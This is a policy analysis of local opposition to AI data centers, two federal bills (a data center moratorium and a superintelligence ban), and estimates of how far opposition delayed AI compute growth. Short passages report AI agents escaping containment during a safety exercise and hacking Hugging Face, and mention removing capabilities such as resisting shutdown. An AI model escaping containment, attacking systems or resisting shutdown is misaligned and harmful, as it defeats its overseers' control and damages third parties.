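The reasons that Trapnell and Whalen report from voters and activists are mostly the same material grievances as in the earlier disputes. Jamil Davis, who organizes in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he knocked on a door.

These accounts do not show how many people hold each view or how much fear of AI itself contributes. A Politico poll found that about two in three Americans see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. If that poll and Gallup's are both accurate, more than a third of Americans must hold that view and also oppose a local data center. The overlap does not show that one view causes the other, since someone who worries about extinction could vote against a data center only because of the noise.

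This matters for any attempt to use the votes as leverage over AI models, because companies can address material grievances without changing their models. Rogelberg reported that after the election, OpenAI and other AI companies were trying to rebrand their construction plans and promising more benefits to host communities.

### The races for Congress and governor

The ballot measures are much clearer evidence of voters' views on data centers than the candidate races held the same day, because a vote for a senator also reflects the candidate's party and positions on other issues.

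In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, because a voter can call several issues major factors and still choose the candidate of the party they always support. The poll also combined AI with data centers, so its results don't distinguish concern about electricity bills from concern about what AI models may do.

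Ohio's Senate race is one of the stronger possible exceptions. Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his campaign, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and won. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) argues that the issue also contributed to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, winning in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. A national swing that large could have elected both candidates even if data centers had not been an issue.

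The candidate races could still affect construction more than the local measures. Hashim expects the newly elected Democratic governors of Georgia and Texas to restrict data centers further. Whether or not data centers helped elect them, each will influence a far larger market than any town that voted on a ban.

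## The federal moratorium bill and the dispute over using it to slow AI

The proposed Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would halt the construction of AI data centers nationwide until new federal laws protect the public from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version in June. Unlike New York's order and the November ballot measures, the bill links data center construction to rules on AI models, because one condition for lifting the halt is federal approval of AI products before release. Congress has not passed the bill, and in September Sanders proposed another that would restrict advanced AI directly.

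### How the bill came about

In December 2025 more than 200 environmental groups, led by Food & Water Watch, asked House and Senate leaders for a national halt to data center construction, citing electricity bills and the climate (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). Sanders then became the first lawmaker to support them. His reasons differed somewhat from theirs, as he cited AI's effects on employment and on children's development (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*).

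By March the sponsors were presenting the bill as a way to slow AI itself. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the same emphasis, opening with ten warnings or plans from prominent people in technology and business. Nine concern what AI may do, such as eliminate jobs or wipe out humanity, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10 to 20 percent chance. Only one is about a data center, a site in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

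### What the bill would stop

The bill counts a site as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. The first is that a company uses the site to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define, and this test has no minimum size. The second is that the site can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its hardware directly with liquid. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus among subsidiaries.

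The 20-kilowatt figure is about twice what an ordinary rack draws and less than a fifth of what a standard rack of AI chips draws. A 30-megawatt data center built for a bank could therefore fall under the bill without running any AI. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, makes this objection in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, noting that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. But a narrower definition would let a company build a cloud computing site and fill it with AI chips later. Inspectors can also check a building's wiring and cooling more easily than what its tenants are computing.

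The halt would apply to work already under way, because construction may not "commence or proceed". Crews would have to leave The Barn in Saline Township half-built. The bill would also stop companies from upgrading existing sites. It does not define upgrading, but the word could cover replacing old AI chips with new ones, in which case companies could keep running their current data centers but not modernize them.

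### What would end the halt

Congress would have to pass one or more laws that meet all of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Federal review and approval of AI products before release | AI models |
| Policies to prevent AI from displacing workers | Economic effects of AI |
| Sharing of AI companies' wealth with the public | Economic effects of AI |
| No increase in consumers' electricity or utility bills | Data centers |
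| No harm to the environment or worsening of climate change | Data centers |
| Power for affected communities to approve or reject a site | Data centers |
| No government subsidies | Data centers |
| Union jobs with strong labor standards | Data centers |

Only the review of products directly concerns AI models. It could be a very strong rule, because the government would have to ensure that a product is "safe and effective" and does not threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". But it applies only before release, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without asking for approval. The review also would not necessarily prevent accidents during testing. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face,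 a platform for sharing AI models.

The bill also orders the Energy Department to report every quarter on each AI data center. The reports must cover 11 topics, including water, noise, cooling chemicals and wages. The list omits how much computing a site does and which models companies train there, both of which a regulator of frontier AI would probably want to know.

The moratorium would end once Congress had passed laws meeting the bill's conditions and expressly declared in one of them that the moratorium was over. The bill could not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium at any time without passing those laws. Still, companies would be unable to build if Congress did nothing, whereas now they can build unless Congress stops them. Under the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement, 41 senators could block a repeal.

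### The limits on chip exports

A halt in one country would encourage companies to build in others. To prevent this, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those the bill calls for in the United States. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and storage if the buyer intends to use them in an AI data center or to train or run AI models at scale.

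Comparable laws would have to cover subsidies, labor standards, community consent and the review of AI products. Probably no country has laws covering all of these, so the ban would at first apply to nearly every country, including close allies. It would take effect the day the bill became law, even though the United States would not yet have such laws either.

The hardware limits matter because developers can respond to a local refusal by building elsewhere, which has weakened most such refusals. A federal halt would prevent them from moving projects to other states, and the export ban is meant to prevent them from moving projects to other countries.

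### The argument for leverage

The case for using data centers to influence AI has four steps:

1. Companies need new data centers to build more capable AI.
2. Opponents can block those data centers.
3. Companies that cannot build will accept conditions in order to start again.
4. Those conditions can include rules on AI models.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. Its advocates mostly defend one part each, and they do not all want the same result.

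The best case for acting nationally is in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies. The paper describes a collective action problem. A new data center can raise bills throughout a utility's territory, and a developer that meets resistance can move to a neighboring district with weaker rules, so no town can protect itself alone. The institute's example is xAI's expansion from Memphis into Mississippi, which affects the same people's air. The institute supports a temporary halt to give states, local governments and utility regulators time to write protections, and it wants any federal law to leave them free to set stricter rules. The protections it has in mind are for communities near data centers rather than for people at risk from AI models.

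Sanders and other supporters of a pause want to stop data center construction because they consider AI dangerous, and they see construction as a part of the industry that government can stop. Anton Leicht opposes pauses, but he writes in *Press Play To Continue* that frontier AI depends on a complex supply chain ending in huge data centers, and that shutting it down would be costly but possible.

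Other people who fear an AI catastrophe favor a more modest version, in which they join local campaigns and add something about AI to each. A county commissioner drafting a data center ban could include a clause against releasing untested models in the county. A court might well strike the clause down, since counties have little authority over AI products, but residents would have started to ask what an untested model is. A statewide ballot measure with a similar clause could reach millions of voters even if it failed. This approach relies more on publicity than on withholding compute. It could also endanger an otherwise valid ban by inviting a lawsuit over the AI clause.

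### Does frontier AI need new sites?

Some critics who share Sanders's fears about AI doubt that a halt to construction would gain much time. Existing data centers would keep running. Companies would spend more on getting better results from the chips they already have, and could build power plants to prepare for the end of the halt. On this view, even a year without construction might delay more capable models by only a few months. When construction resumed, a large increase in compute could arrive all at once, which might make progress faster and harder to manage than if construction had never stopped.

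Supporters can find a partial answer in Leicht's account of the industry. According to Leicht, new techniques have tended to arrive just as the hardware to use them became available, so shortages of chips and data centers keep limiting progress. If that is right, a halt would soon affect research, especially if the ban on upgrades stopped companies from installing better chips. A shortage would also force companies to choose which experiments to run.

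But Leicht draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Because progress depends on visible infrastructure owned by a few large companies, governments can track it and respond to problems as they appear. Leicht considers this situation fortunate and worries that an abrupt halt would end it. The critics therefore dispute the need for new sites less than the claim that slowing construction would make AI safer.

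### Can opponents keep a project from moving abroad?

Purser calls the moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit compute, and limits compute to slow AI. She contrasts data centers with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials that governments can control. A data center mainly needs land, electricity, cooling and fiber, which many countries can offer. When Singapore paused new data centers in 2019, construction continued elsewhere in the region. The Gulf states are now investing heavily in their own AI sites.

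The bill's export ban is meant to keep companies from building data centers abroad instead. A company could build one in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, but it would still need advanced chips, and American firms design most of them. Purser agrees that the United States has considerable influence over the supply of the best chips, but she objects to using it to promote American labor and environmental priorities that other governments do not share. She also warns that long-running export controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips, which reduces that influence over time.

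Leicht adds that a unilateral ban would not affect chips already abroad, which their owners could gather in one place. A lasting pause would need a treaty with no important exceptions, since a single country that refused to join could become the new center of AI development. A country would have good reasons to refuse, including the investment it would attract.

These objections are strongest against a halt that lasts for years. During a shorter halt, foreign chipmakers would have little time to catch up, and companies would have to find land and power abroad for projects planned in the United States. Supporters who want a brief pause to win new laws need the export ban to hold only until Congress passes them, while those who want to stop dangerous AI permanently need something closer to Leicht's treaty.

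If a moratorium drove the industry abroad, the government would also lose some of the influence it hoped to use, since its power to regulate data centers depends partly on their being in the United States. Threatening a moratorium could therefore be more useful than imposing one, provided that companies believed Congress might follow through.

### Would blocked companies bargain?

AI companies would have strong financial reasons to seek a deal. The Barn alone is a $43 billion project, and an unfinished campus earns nothing. Developers have also made concessions when they needed approval, as Related Digital did in Saline Township and Beale did in Pima County.

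Those concessions concerned material grievances, and companies made them to people who controlled a particular site. A federal moratorium would shift the bargaining to Congress, where companies could seek repeal instead of making concessions. They have money for lobbying and could argue that the halt was eliminating construction jobs and helping China. They might consider lobbying for repeal cheaper than accepting a federal review of every product.

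The bill would also have to pass first, and in March 2026 the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). The House version had nine co-sponsors, all Democrats, when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A week later, a House committee was preparing to vote on data center energy legislation but was not considering a moratorium, according to Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026).

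Leicht thought that the bill's unusual allies would hurt it. Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri have agreed before, for example on capping credit card interest rates, without much legislative success. Moderates in both parties tend to distrust ideas that come from both extremes. Leicht noted that moderate Democrats, including Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, rejected the bill within hours, in terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Politicians who want to appear reasonable about AI might find it useful to condemn the moratorium.

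The midterm elections weakened this objection somewhat. On November 17, a group of House Democrats and newly elected members called for the bill's passage at a Food & Water Watch event. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that they included Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. Hawley wanted the Senate to act on a moratorium before Republicans lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Bobic's *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution* (2026) found that many Republican candidates had also promised during the campaign to pause new data centers.

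Even so, President Trump supports building more data centers and can veto a moratorium. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A moratorium remains unlikely before the next presidential term, although companies might accept weaker rules earlier if they thought the pressure would keep growing.

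### Would the bargain include rules on AI models?

Leicht's criticism is most convincing here. A moratorium could pass only with the support of people worried about jobs, the environment, electricity bills, inequality and AI catastrophe. Nearly all of these concerns have larger constituencies than catastrophe does. Leicht expects that negotiators who had to give something up would drop the parts that matter most for safety. The result might be a halt to construction without the export ban, or limits on releasing models but not on using them internally. Politicians hoping to run for president would also want a quick success to campaign on, while an international treaty could take many years.

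Leicht argues that a halt confined to the United States could be worse than no halt, and that safety advocates who supported it would have helped to create the outcome they feared, because compute, money and skilled researchers would move to countries where American voters have no influence.

Supporters' statements since then fit Leicht's prediction that safety would be a low priority. AI Now argues for a moratorium without calling for any review of AI models. At the November event, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy costs, strain on the grid, and dirty air and water. McGovern did accuse the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI", so the wider concern remained, but it was not every speaker's main one. If Congress offered these members protection from higher energy bills and a local veto over data centers, some might consider the problem solved.

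Purser sees the same weakness in the bill. She describes its conditions as a "progressive policy grab bag" and argues that tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. She also points out that Sanders's statement on the moratorium put the environment and electricity first, then jobs, and AI safety last. The statement cited Denver's moratorium on data centers as support, though Denver had acted over land use and electricity.

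The best reply comes from a reader whose comment was published with Purser's essay. The commenter sees the bill as a way to build a coalition. People who already worry about their water or jobs may listen to a warning about AI from someone who takes those worries seriously. The commenter compares this to the campaign for more housing, which brings together developers, renters, libertarians and socialists who otherwise have little in common. Even a bill with no chance of passing could help connect groups with different worries and lead to a better bill.

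The housing comparison has a limit. Libertarians and socialists in that campaign both want more homes, though for different reasons. Opponents of data centers agree on stopping construction but may disagree about when to let it resume. Moving the site or improving its power contract would satisfy many of them, but neither change would reassure someone who fears that AI will escape human control. The coalition is therefore likely to weaken during any negotiations, which is when safety advocates would need it most.

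A written requirement could help hold it together. Under the Moratorium Act as drafted, lower utility bills alone would not meet the conditions for ending the halt, because Congress would also have to require the review of AI products. This would help only if the review condition survived into the final bill and enough members then refused to repeal the halt until it was met.

### Could the attempt make AI regulation harder?

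Some safety advocates worry less about whether the moratorium would work than about how it could affect their reputation. They fear that voters and politicians will come to see AI safety as a left-wing environmental cause that relies on weak claims about water. Industry supporters could then dismiss a serious proposal to regulate AI as part of the same cause. Purser also thinks a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety a left-wing issue when it needs support from both parties, though she acknowledges that it might instead push Republicans to think harder about the subject.

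The criticism of the environmental claims is partly right, because the complaint about water was weak against Project Blue's final design. The complaint about electricity bills is much better founded, at least in the PJM region. A safety advocate could work with local opponents on electricity bills without repeating exaggerated claims about water.

Partisanship looks like less of a risk than it did in early 2026. Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, both oppose data centers, and large majorities in both Republican and Democratic areas voted for local limits. But Republican support has mostly concerned the effects of data centers. For example, Hawley's earlier bill with the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal would require data centers to have their own power source so that other customers do not pay for it. Such support gives little indication of how many Republicans would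 vote to require federal approval of AI products.

Supporters of radical proposals often say that such proposals make moderate ones look more reasonable. Leicht doubted this would work for the moratorium, because no moderates were offering a gentler version of it. By late September, however, several prominent Democrats had plans to regulate AI. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Governor Wes Moore of Maryland had announced one, and that Governor Gavin Newsom of California had ordered faster work on independent oversight of AI companies. The moratorium proposal may have helped prompt these plans, but the summer's AI incidents explain them at least as well.

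### Is a pause a form of democratic control?

*Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" that would not give the public control over how AI develops. Moratoriums use local opposition and permit delays, the tools of neighborhood politics, against problems as large as job loss and carbon emissions. The article also argues that a halt would probably concentrate wealth further. For example, existing data centers could become more valuable if nobody could build new ones, and large technology companies own many of them.

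Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could reply that their bill includes public control among its conditions. It requires that communities have the power to reject a data center and that the public share in AI companies' wealth. But while a pause would allow time for democratic decisions, the bill leaves nearly all the details to future laws, including who reviews an AI product, what evidence a company must provide and how the public would share the wealth.

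Purser and Leicht would rather start on the decisions now. Purser suggests a stronger federal AI safety institute with mandatory evaluations of frontier models, separate controls on chip exports, protection for whistleblowers and better unemployment insurance. Leicht would begin with transparency and reporting rules, then build a system of independent audits and use their findings to choose more specific laws.

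Both programs address AI models more precisely than a halt to construction does, but neither explains as clearly how to overcome opposition from the industry and the president. This is their main disagreement with advocates of using a moratorium as leverage. A data center moratorium is a distraction if good rules are missing because lawmakers lack well-designed proposals. But if lawmakers have proposals and lack the political strength to pass them, a popular movement that can stop construction could help.

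### The bill against superintelligence

Over the summer of 2026 Sanders shifted his focus from data centers to AI itself. Common Dreams reported that in August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause AI development and warning that senators would act if they did not. On September 3 he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

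*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is broad because it includes systems that only match human abilities, and companies and regulators could easily disagree about which models already meet it.

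The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had safety rules in place. The table compares it with the Moratorium Act, using the sponsors' summary and the Associated Press account for the newer bill.

| | Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Advanced AI development, and superintelligence permanently |
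| What would end the pause | New laws on AI products, jobs and data centers | A working federal agency with rules and a review process |
| When government would check AI systems | Before release | At all stages, with approval before deployment |
| Conditions on bills, subsidies and unions | Yes | None in the summary |
| Approach to other countries | Ban on hardware exports without comparable laws | International agreements, work with allies and export controls |
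| Penalties | None specified | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |

Monitoring AI systems at all stages would cover models that companies are still testing or use only internally, which the Moratorium Act's review might miss. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

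The sponsors' reasons also changed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the July escape of OpenAI's agents, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and the companies' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Neither the announcement nor the summary mentions data centers. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

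The new bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, as the Moratorium Act had, and made no progress there in the autumn. On December 2, Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, explains that the declaration had no legal force because only the president can declare a national emergency. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. He is due to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, so he could hold hearings on AI and jobs, but the Commerce Committee has handled both bills.

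### One cause or two?

In the December speech, Sanders used the local ballot results as evidence for his new bill. Giella reports that Sanders called them an "unmistakable message" and told Congress to start listening to the public. He was asking for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, though no town had voted on either.

Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centers helped the cause of AI safety. Sanders supported a moratorium before data centers became a major election issue, and the votes then gave him proof that a large part of the public would accept limits on the industry. Curi (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*, describes existential risk as the next political fight Sanders is preparing for the 2028 election. She notes that Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has supported similar proposals. Michigan has had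 some of the most intense disputes over data centers, but that does not show they shaped El-Sayed's views.

The contents of the two bills suggest that concern about the local effects of data centers is separating from concern about AI itself. The Moratorium Act covered both electricity prices and AI review, while the September bill kept the concern about AI but left out electricity prices, subsidies and union jobs. Two weeks after the election, Food & Water Watch and its allies in the House were still campaigning for the Moratorium Act, citing energy and pollution among their main reasons. The September bill responded to a series of AI incidents, and Sanders might well have written it even if no town had ever objected to a data center.

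The two causes seem to share an audience and some political momentum but to be developing separate demands. Separate demands give safety advocates a clearer proposal, close to Purser's advice to regulate the technology directly, though she did not call for a ban. They also lose most of the leverage of local opposition, because a county can refuse to rezone farmland whether or not Congress acts, but it has no authority to pause AI development or inspect a model. Local opponents can help the September bill mainly as voters, and they have not yet had to choose between cheaper electricity and safer AI.

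## How much opposition has slowed the growth of AI computing

Blocking data centers gives opponents leverage over AI only if it reduces the supply of compute. In the first nine months of 2026, developers canceled projects worth at least $260 billion after local opposition. Few of those projects would have opened that year, however, and developers moved or redesigned some of the others. By the end of 2026, opposition had probably delayed the industry's growth by no more than two or three months, though the effect could be larger from 2028.

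### Three counts of stopped projects

Three organizations regularly count the projects that local opposition has stopped. They use different definitions, and all three sell research or advice on the subject.

Data Center Watch, the tracker run by 10a Labs, counts both blocked and delayed projects. Its first report defines a project as blocked if officials refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition, and as delayed if its schedule has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. Delayed projects made up $46 billion of that report's $64 billion total, and the Digital Gateway alone accounted for more than half of the $46 billion. 10a Labs publishes summaries for free and sells the full reports.

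Heatmap Pro, a paid service from the news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that about half of the projects that faced local opposition that year were canceled. It says those projects were canceled "after" sustained opposition, so there may have been other causes.

Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct, has the narrowest definition of projects that failed because of local opposition. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez 2026) explains that Relae includes only sites of at least 100 megawatts or those the developer describes as serving AI. It leaves out projects that failed for other reasons, such as trouble connecting to the grid. But its first list of 46 projects included 14 that had only stalled, as well as Project Blue, which is under construction. Relae advises developers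 on how to avoid opposition, and its clients include Microsoft.

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 projects, $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | 45 projects, $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September | $260 billion | Canceled |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | $130 billion | Canceled |
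| Relae | July to September | 16 projects, $64 billion | Denied, banned or withdrawn |

The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). In the third quarter, local governments denied seven projects and used zoning bans to stop four, and developers withdrew five, according to Relae data in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Relae counted seven projects in all in the same quarter of 2025.

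Relae's total since 2024 is almost certainly $271 billion, not the $271 million given in Johnson (2026), *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. Relae's figure for the third quarter of 2026 alone is $64 billion. Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked* had already put the total at more than $170 billion by mid-May. Adding the third quarter brings it to more than $234 billion, without counting the six weeks in between.

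### Why announced dollars overstate lost capacity

Developers have no standard way to calculate a project's cost, and only some of their figures include servers, land and power plants. Where a developer gives only a project's power, Relae assumes a cost of $12 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's typical cost, which includes servers, works out to $44 million per megawatt. Heatmap's $260 billion would pay for about 6 gigawatts at Epoch AI's cost or about 22 gigawatts at Relae's.

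Many announced projects were also unlikely to open on time, or at all. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) point out that anyone can announce a data center without having a customer, financing or equipment. By April 2026, Texas's grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where the three work, takes a project more seriously once it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and permits. Most cancellations happen before a project reaches that stage. If a county rejects a data center that existed only on paper, a tracker may record a loss of billions of dollars even though no usable capacity has been lost.

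Two very different accounts of the industry appeared within a week of each other in October 2026. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian 2026) described a huge number of projects falling through. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin 2026) reported that the largest technology companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar sites despite state restrictions. The accounts could both be accurate if most of the failed projects were at an early stage.

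Trackers also count a project as blocked when its developer moves it to another site. In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project near Buckeye, Arizona, after residents objected. Three months later it announced a similar one nearby. Data Center Watch treats a replacement like this as a separate project, so the first one stays on its list of blocked projects.

Heatmap considers its total an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost. The total also leaves out sites that companies drop before the public hears of them, and no tracker can count proposals that developers never made because they expected opposition. But these omissions are probably worth less than the projects in the total that would never have opened anyway.

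### Opposition, or a shortage of power and equipment?

A project that residents fight may fail for other reasons. In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer dropped a 250-megawatt data center after protests over water, air quality and costs. The developer blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction, Fortune reported. If the protests led to those changes, they also helped stop the project.

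Shortages delay many projects that face little opposition. Sightline Climate, a data firm, estimated that up to half of the world's data centers due in 2026 could be late (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). It blamed limited power and scarce grid equipment as well as opposition. In February, Innis (*Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies*, 2026) reported that construction in major North American markets had fallen for the first time since 2020 and attributed the fall to project delays. Existing data centers were fuller than ever, so weak demand was probably not the cause.

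Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's estimate relied on unrealistic announcements. They found that two technology companies alone had more capacity under construction than Sightline had counted for the whole country. In the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of year-end North American capacity by about 1 percent for sites that the largest companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for colocation sites. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to criticize a rival's. But it also sells warnings about delays, so it has little incentive to overlook them.

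The largest companies still had plenty of money to spend. In May 2026 the credit rating agency Moody's forecast that six of them would spend $785 billion that year and nearly $1 trillion in 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*). Moody's considered chip shortages a more severe limit in the near term than local opposition.

As long as chips or transformers are the scarcest input, blocking one data center may allow another to open sooner. Several major manufacturers of electrical equipment have orders for the next three to four years, so if one project falls through, the next buyer takes its place in the queue. The same goes for AI chips. Opposition reduces the national total of AI computing only when approved sites with power are harder to get than the equipment to fill them.

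Shortages of grid capacity can also provoke opposition. A new grid connection can take seven to ten years in some metropolitan areas, so developers build gas plants on site. Neighbors who might have accepted a quiet data center then object to the pollution.

### Project Jupiter's delay

Opposition has combined with other problems at Project Jupiter, the New Mexico complex for OpenAI and Oracle. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the complex to receive its first power in 2029 rather than 2027.

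In November 2025 the project applied for permits for two gas power plants. Each application proposed a limit just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter air pollution rules apply. State reviewers calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons a year and the other up to 388. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, the state postponed its decision by three months and ordered a hearing. Oracle then withdrew the gas turbines and proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

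The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators began a full review in May after the developer missed a deadline for historic preservation approval. Environmental groups had intervened in the federal case. In June, Oracle was still telling investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.

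Opponents slowed each of these steps, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, but the lack of a pipeline would have been a serious problem even without opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues think opposition rarely kills a well-funded project of this size. But it can add enough months to make the project miss other deadlines, causing a much longer delay.

### How many months of growth do the losses represent?

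A large loss of capacity causes only a short delay if capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The record for a single site rose from 100,000 at xAI's Colossus in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026, and the overall trend is a doubling every seven months.

If capacity doubles every seven months, losing half of it delays the industry by seven months. In general, the delay in months is 7 × log₂(1 ÷ the share of capacity that remains), so losing 10 percent causes a delay of about 1.1 months.

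The largest site is an imperfect measure of how much opposition has slowed growth, because it could keep growing while opponents blocked dozens of smaller ones. Total capacity would be a better measure. S&P Global puts the power demand of all US data centers at 82.3 gigawatts in 2026, up 28 percent in a year. The table uses both growth rates.

| Capacity lost | Delay if capacity doubles every 7 months | Delay if capacity grows 28% a year |
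|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 10% | 1.1 months | 5.1 months |
| 25% | 2.9 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 34 months |

AI computing is probably growing at closer to the faster rate. S&P Global's figure includes ordinary data centers, which are growing more slowly. It also measures electricity, and newer chips do more computing with the same power.

SemiAnalysis revised its 2026 forecast by at most 5 percent for all causes combined. According to the table, that equals between two weeks and two and a half months of growth. The revisions may not include all of the effect of opposition, because the original forecast may have already allowed for some of it.

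Cancellations give a higher upper limit on the delay. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reports that Heatmap Pro counted 25 projects canceled in 2025, which would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. S&P Global's figures imply that US data centers added about 18 gigawatts in the latest year, so 4.7 gigawatts is about three months of growth. The $260 billion in projects canceled in 2026 would represent between four and 14 months of growth, depending on the cost per megawatt. The delays would be this long only if every canceled project would otherwise have opened and none was replaced.

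Lichtenberg finds that the cost of blocked projects equals 8 to 20 percent of companies' capital spending for one year. Heatmap's later figure would be about a third of the more than $800 billion in capital spending expected in 2026. But comparing a campus's full cost with one year of spending overstates the loss, because a campus can take many years to build.

The table also assumes a single loss, after which growth returns to its old rate. Continuing opposition would have a larger effect. If the industry would normally double its capacity every seven months, but opponents always blocked a tenth of the new capacity, it would be about three months behind after three years. If they blocked half, the industry would need more than five years to reach the capacity it would otherwise have had in three.

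It is too early to know which of these is closer to the truth. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, and SemiAnalysis assumes that most early-stage projects will not open before 2028. The large cancellations of 2026 were therefore unlikely to affect that year's capacity.

### What a year's delay costs a developer

Opposition can be expensive for a developer even if it barely affects the national total of AI computing. In a 2026 model from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, a one-year delay costs a US site more than doubling its electricity price would.

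Leaving a data center idle for a year can cost its investors more than doubling its electricity price for five years. If investors in a $44 billion, one-gigawatt data center need a return of 10 percent a year, a year of idleness costs them $4.4 billion. At full power, the data center would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $526 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling that price for five years would add about $2.6 billion.

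A delay costs a company much less if it happens before the company has bought its servers. Opponents who can hold up a finished site therefore put far more money at risk than those who block a proposal. But residents usually have the most legal power early on, when the developer still needs a rezoning and has spent little.

Because delay is expensive, developers will pay more for electricity if it lets them open sooner, which helps explain why xAI used gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. They may also offer a town generous terms for a quick approval. If the town is likely to refuse or decide slowly, looking for another site may be cheaper.

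### Moving within the United States

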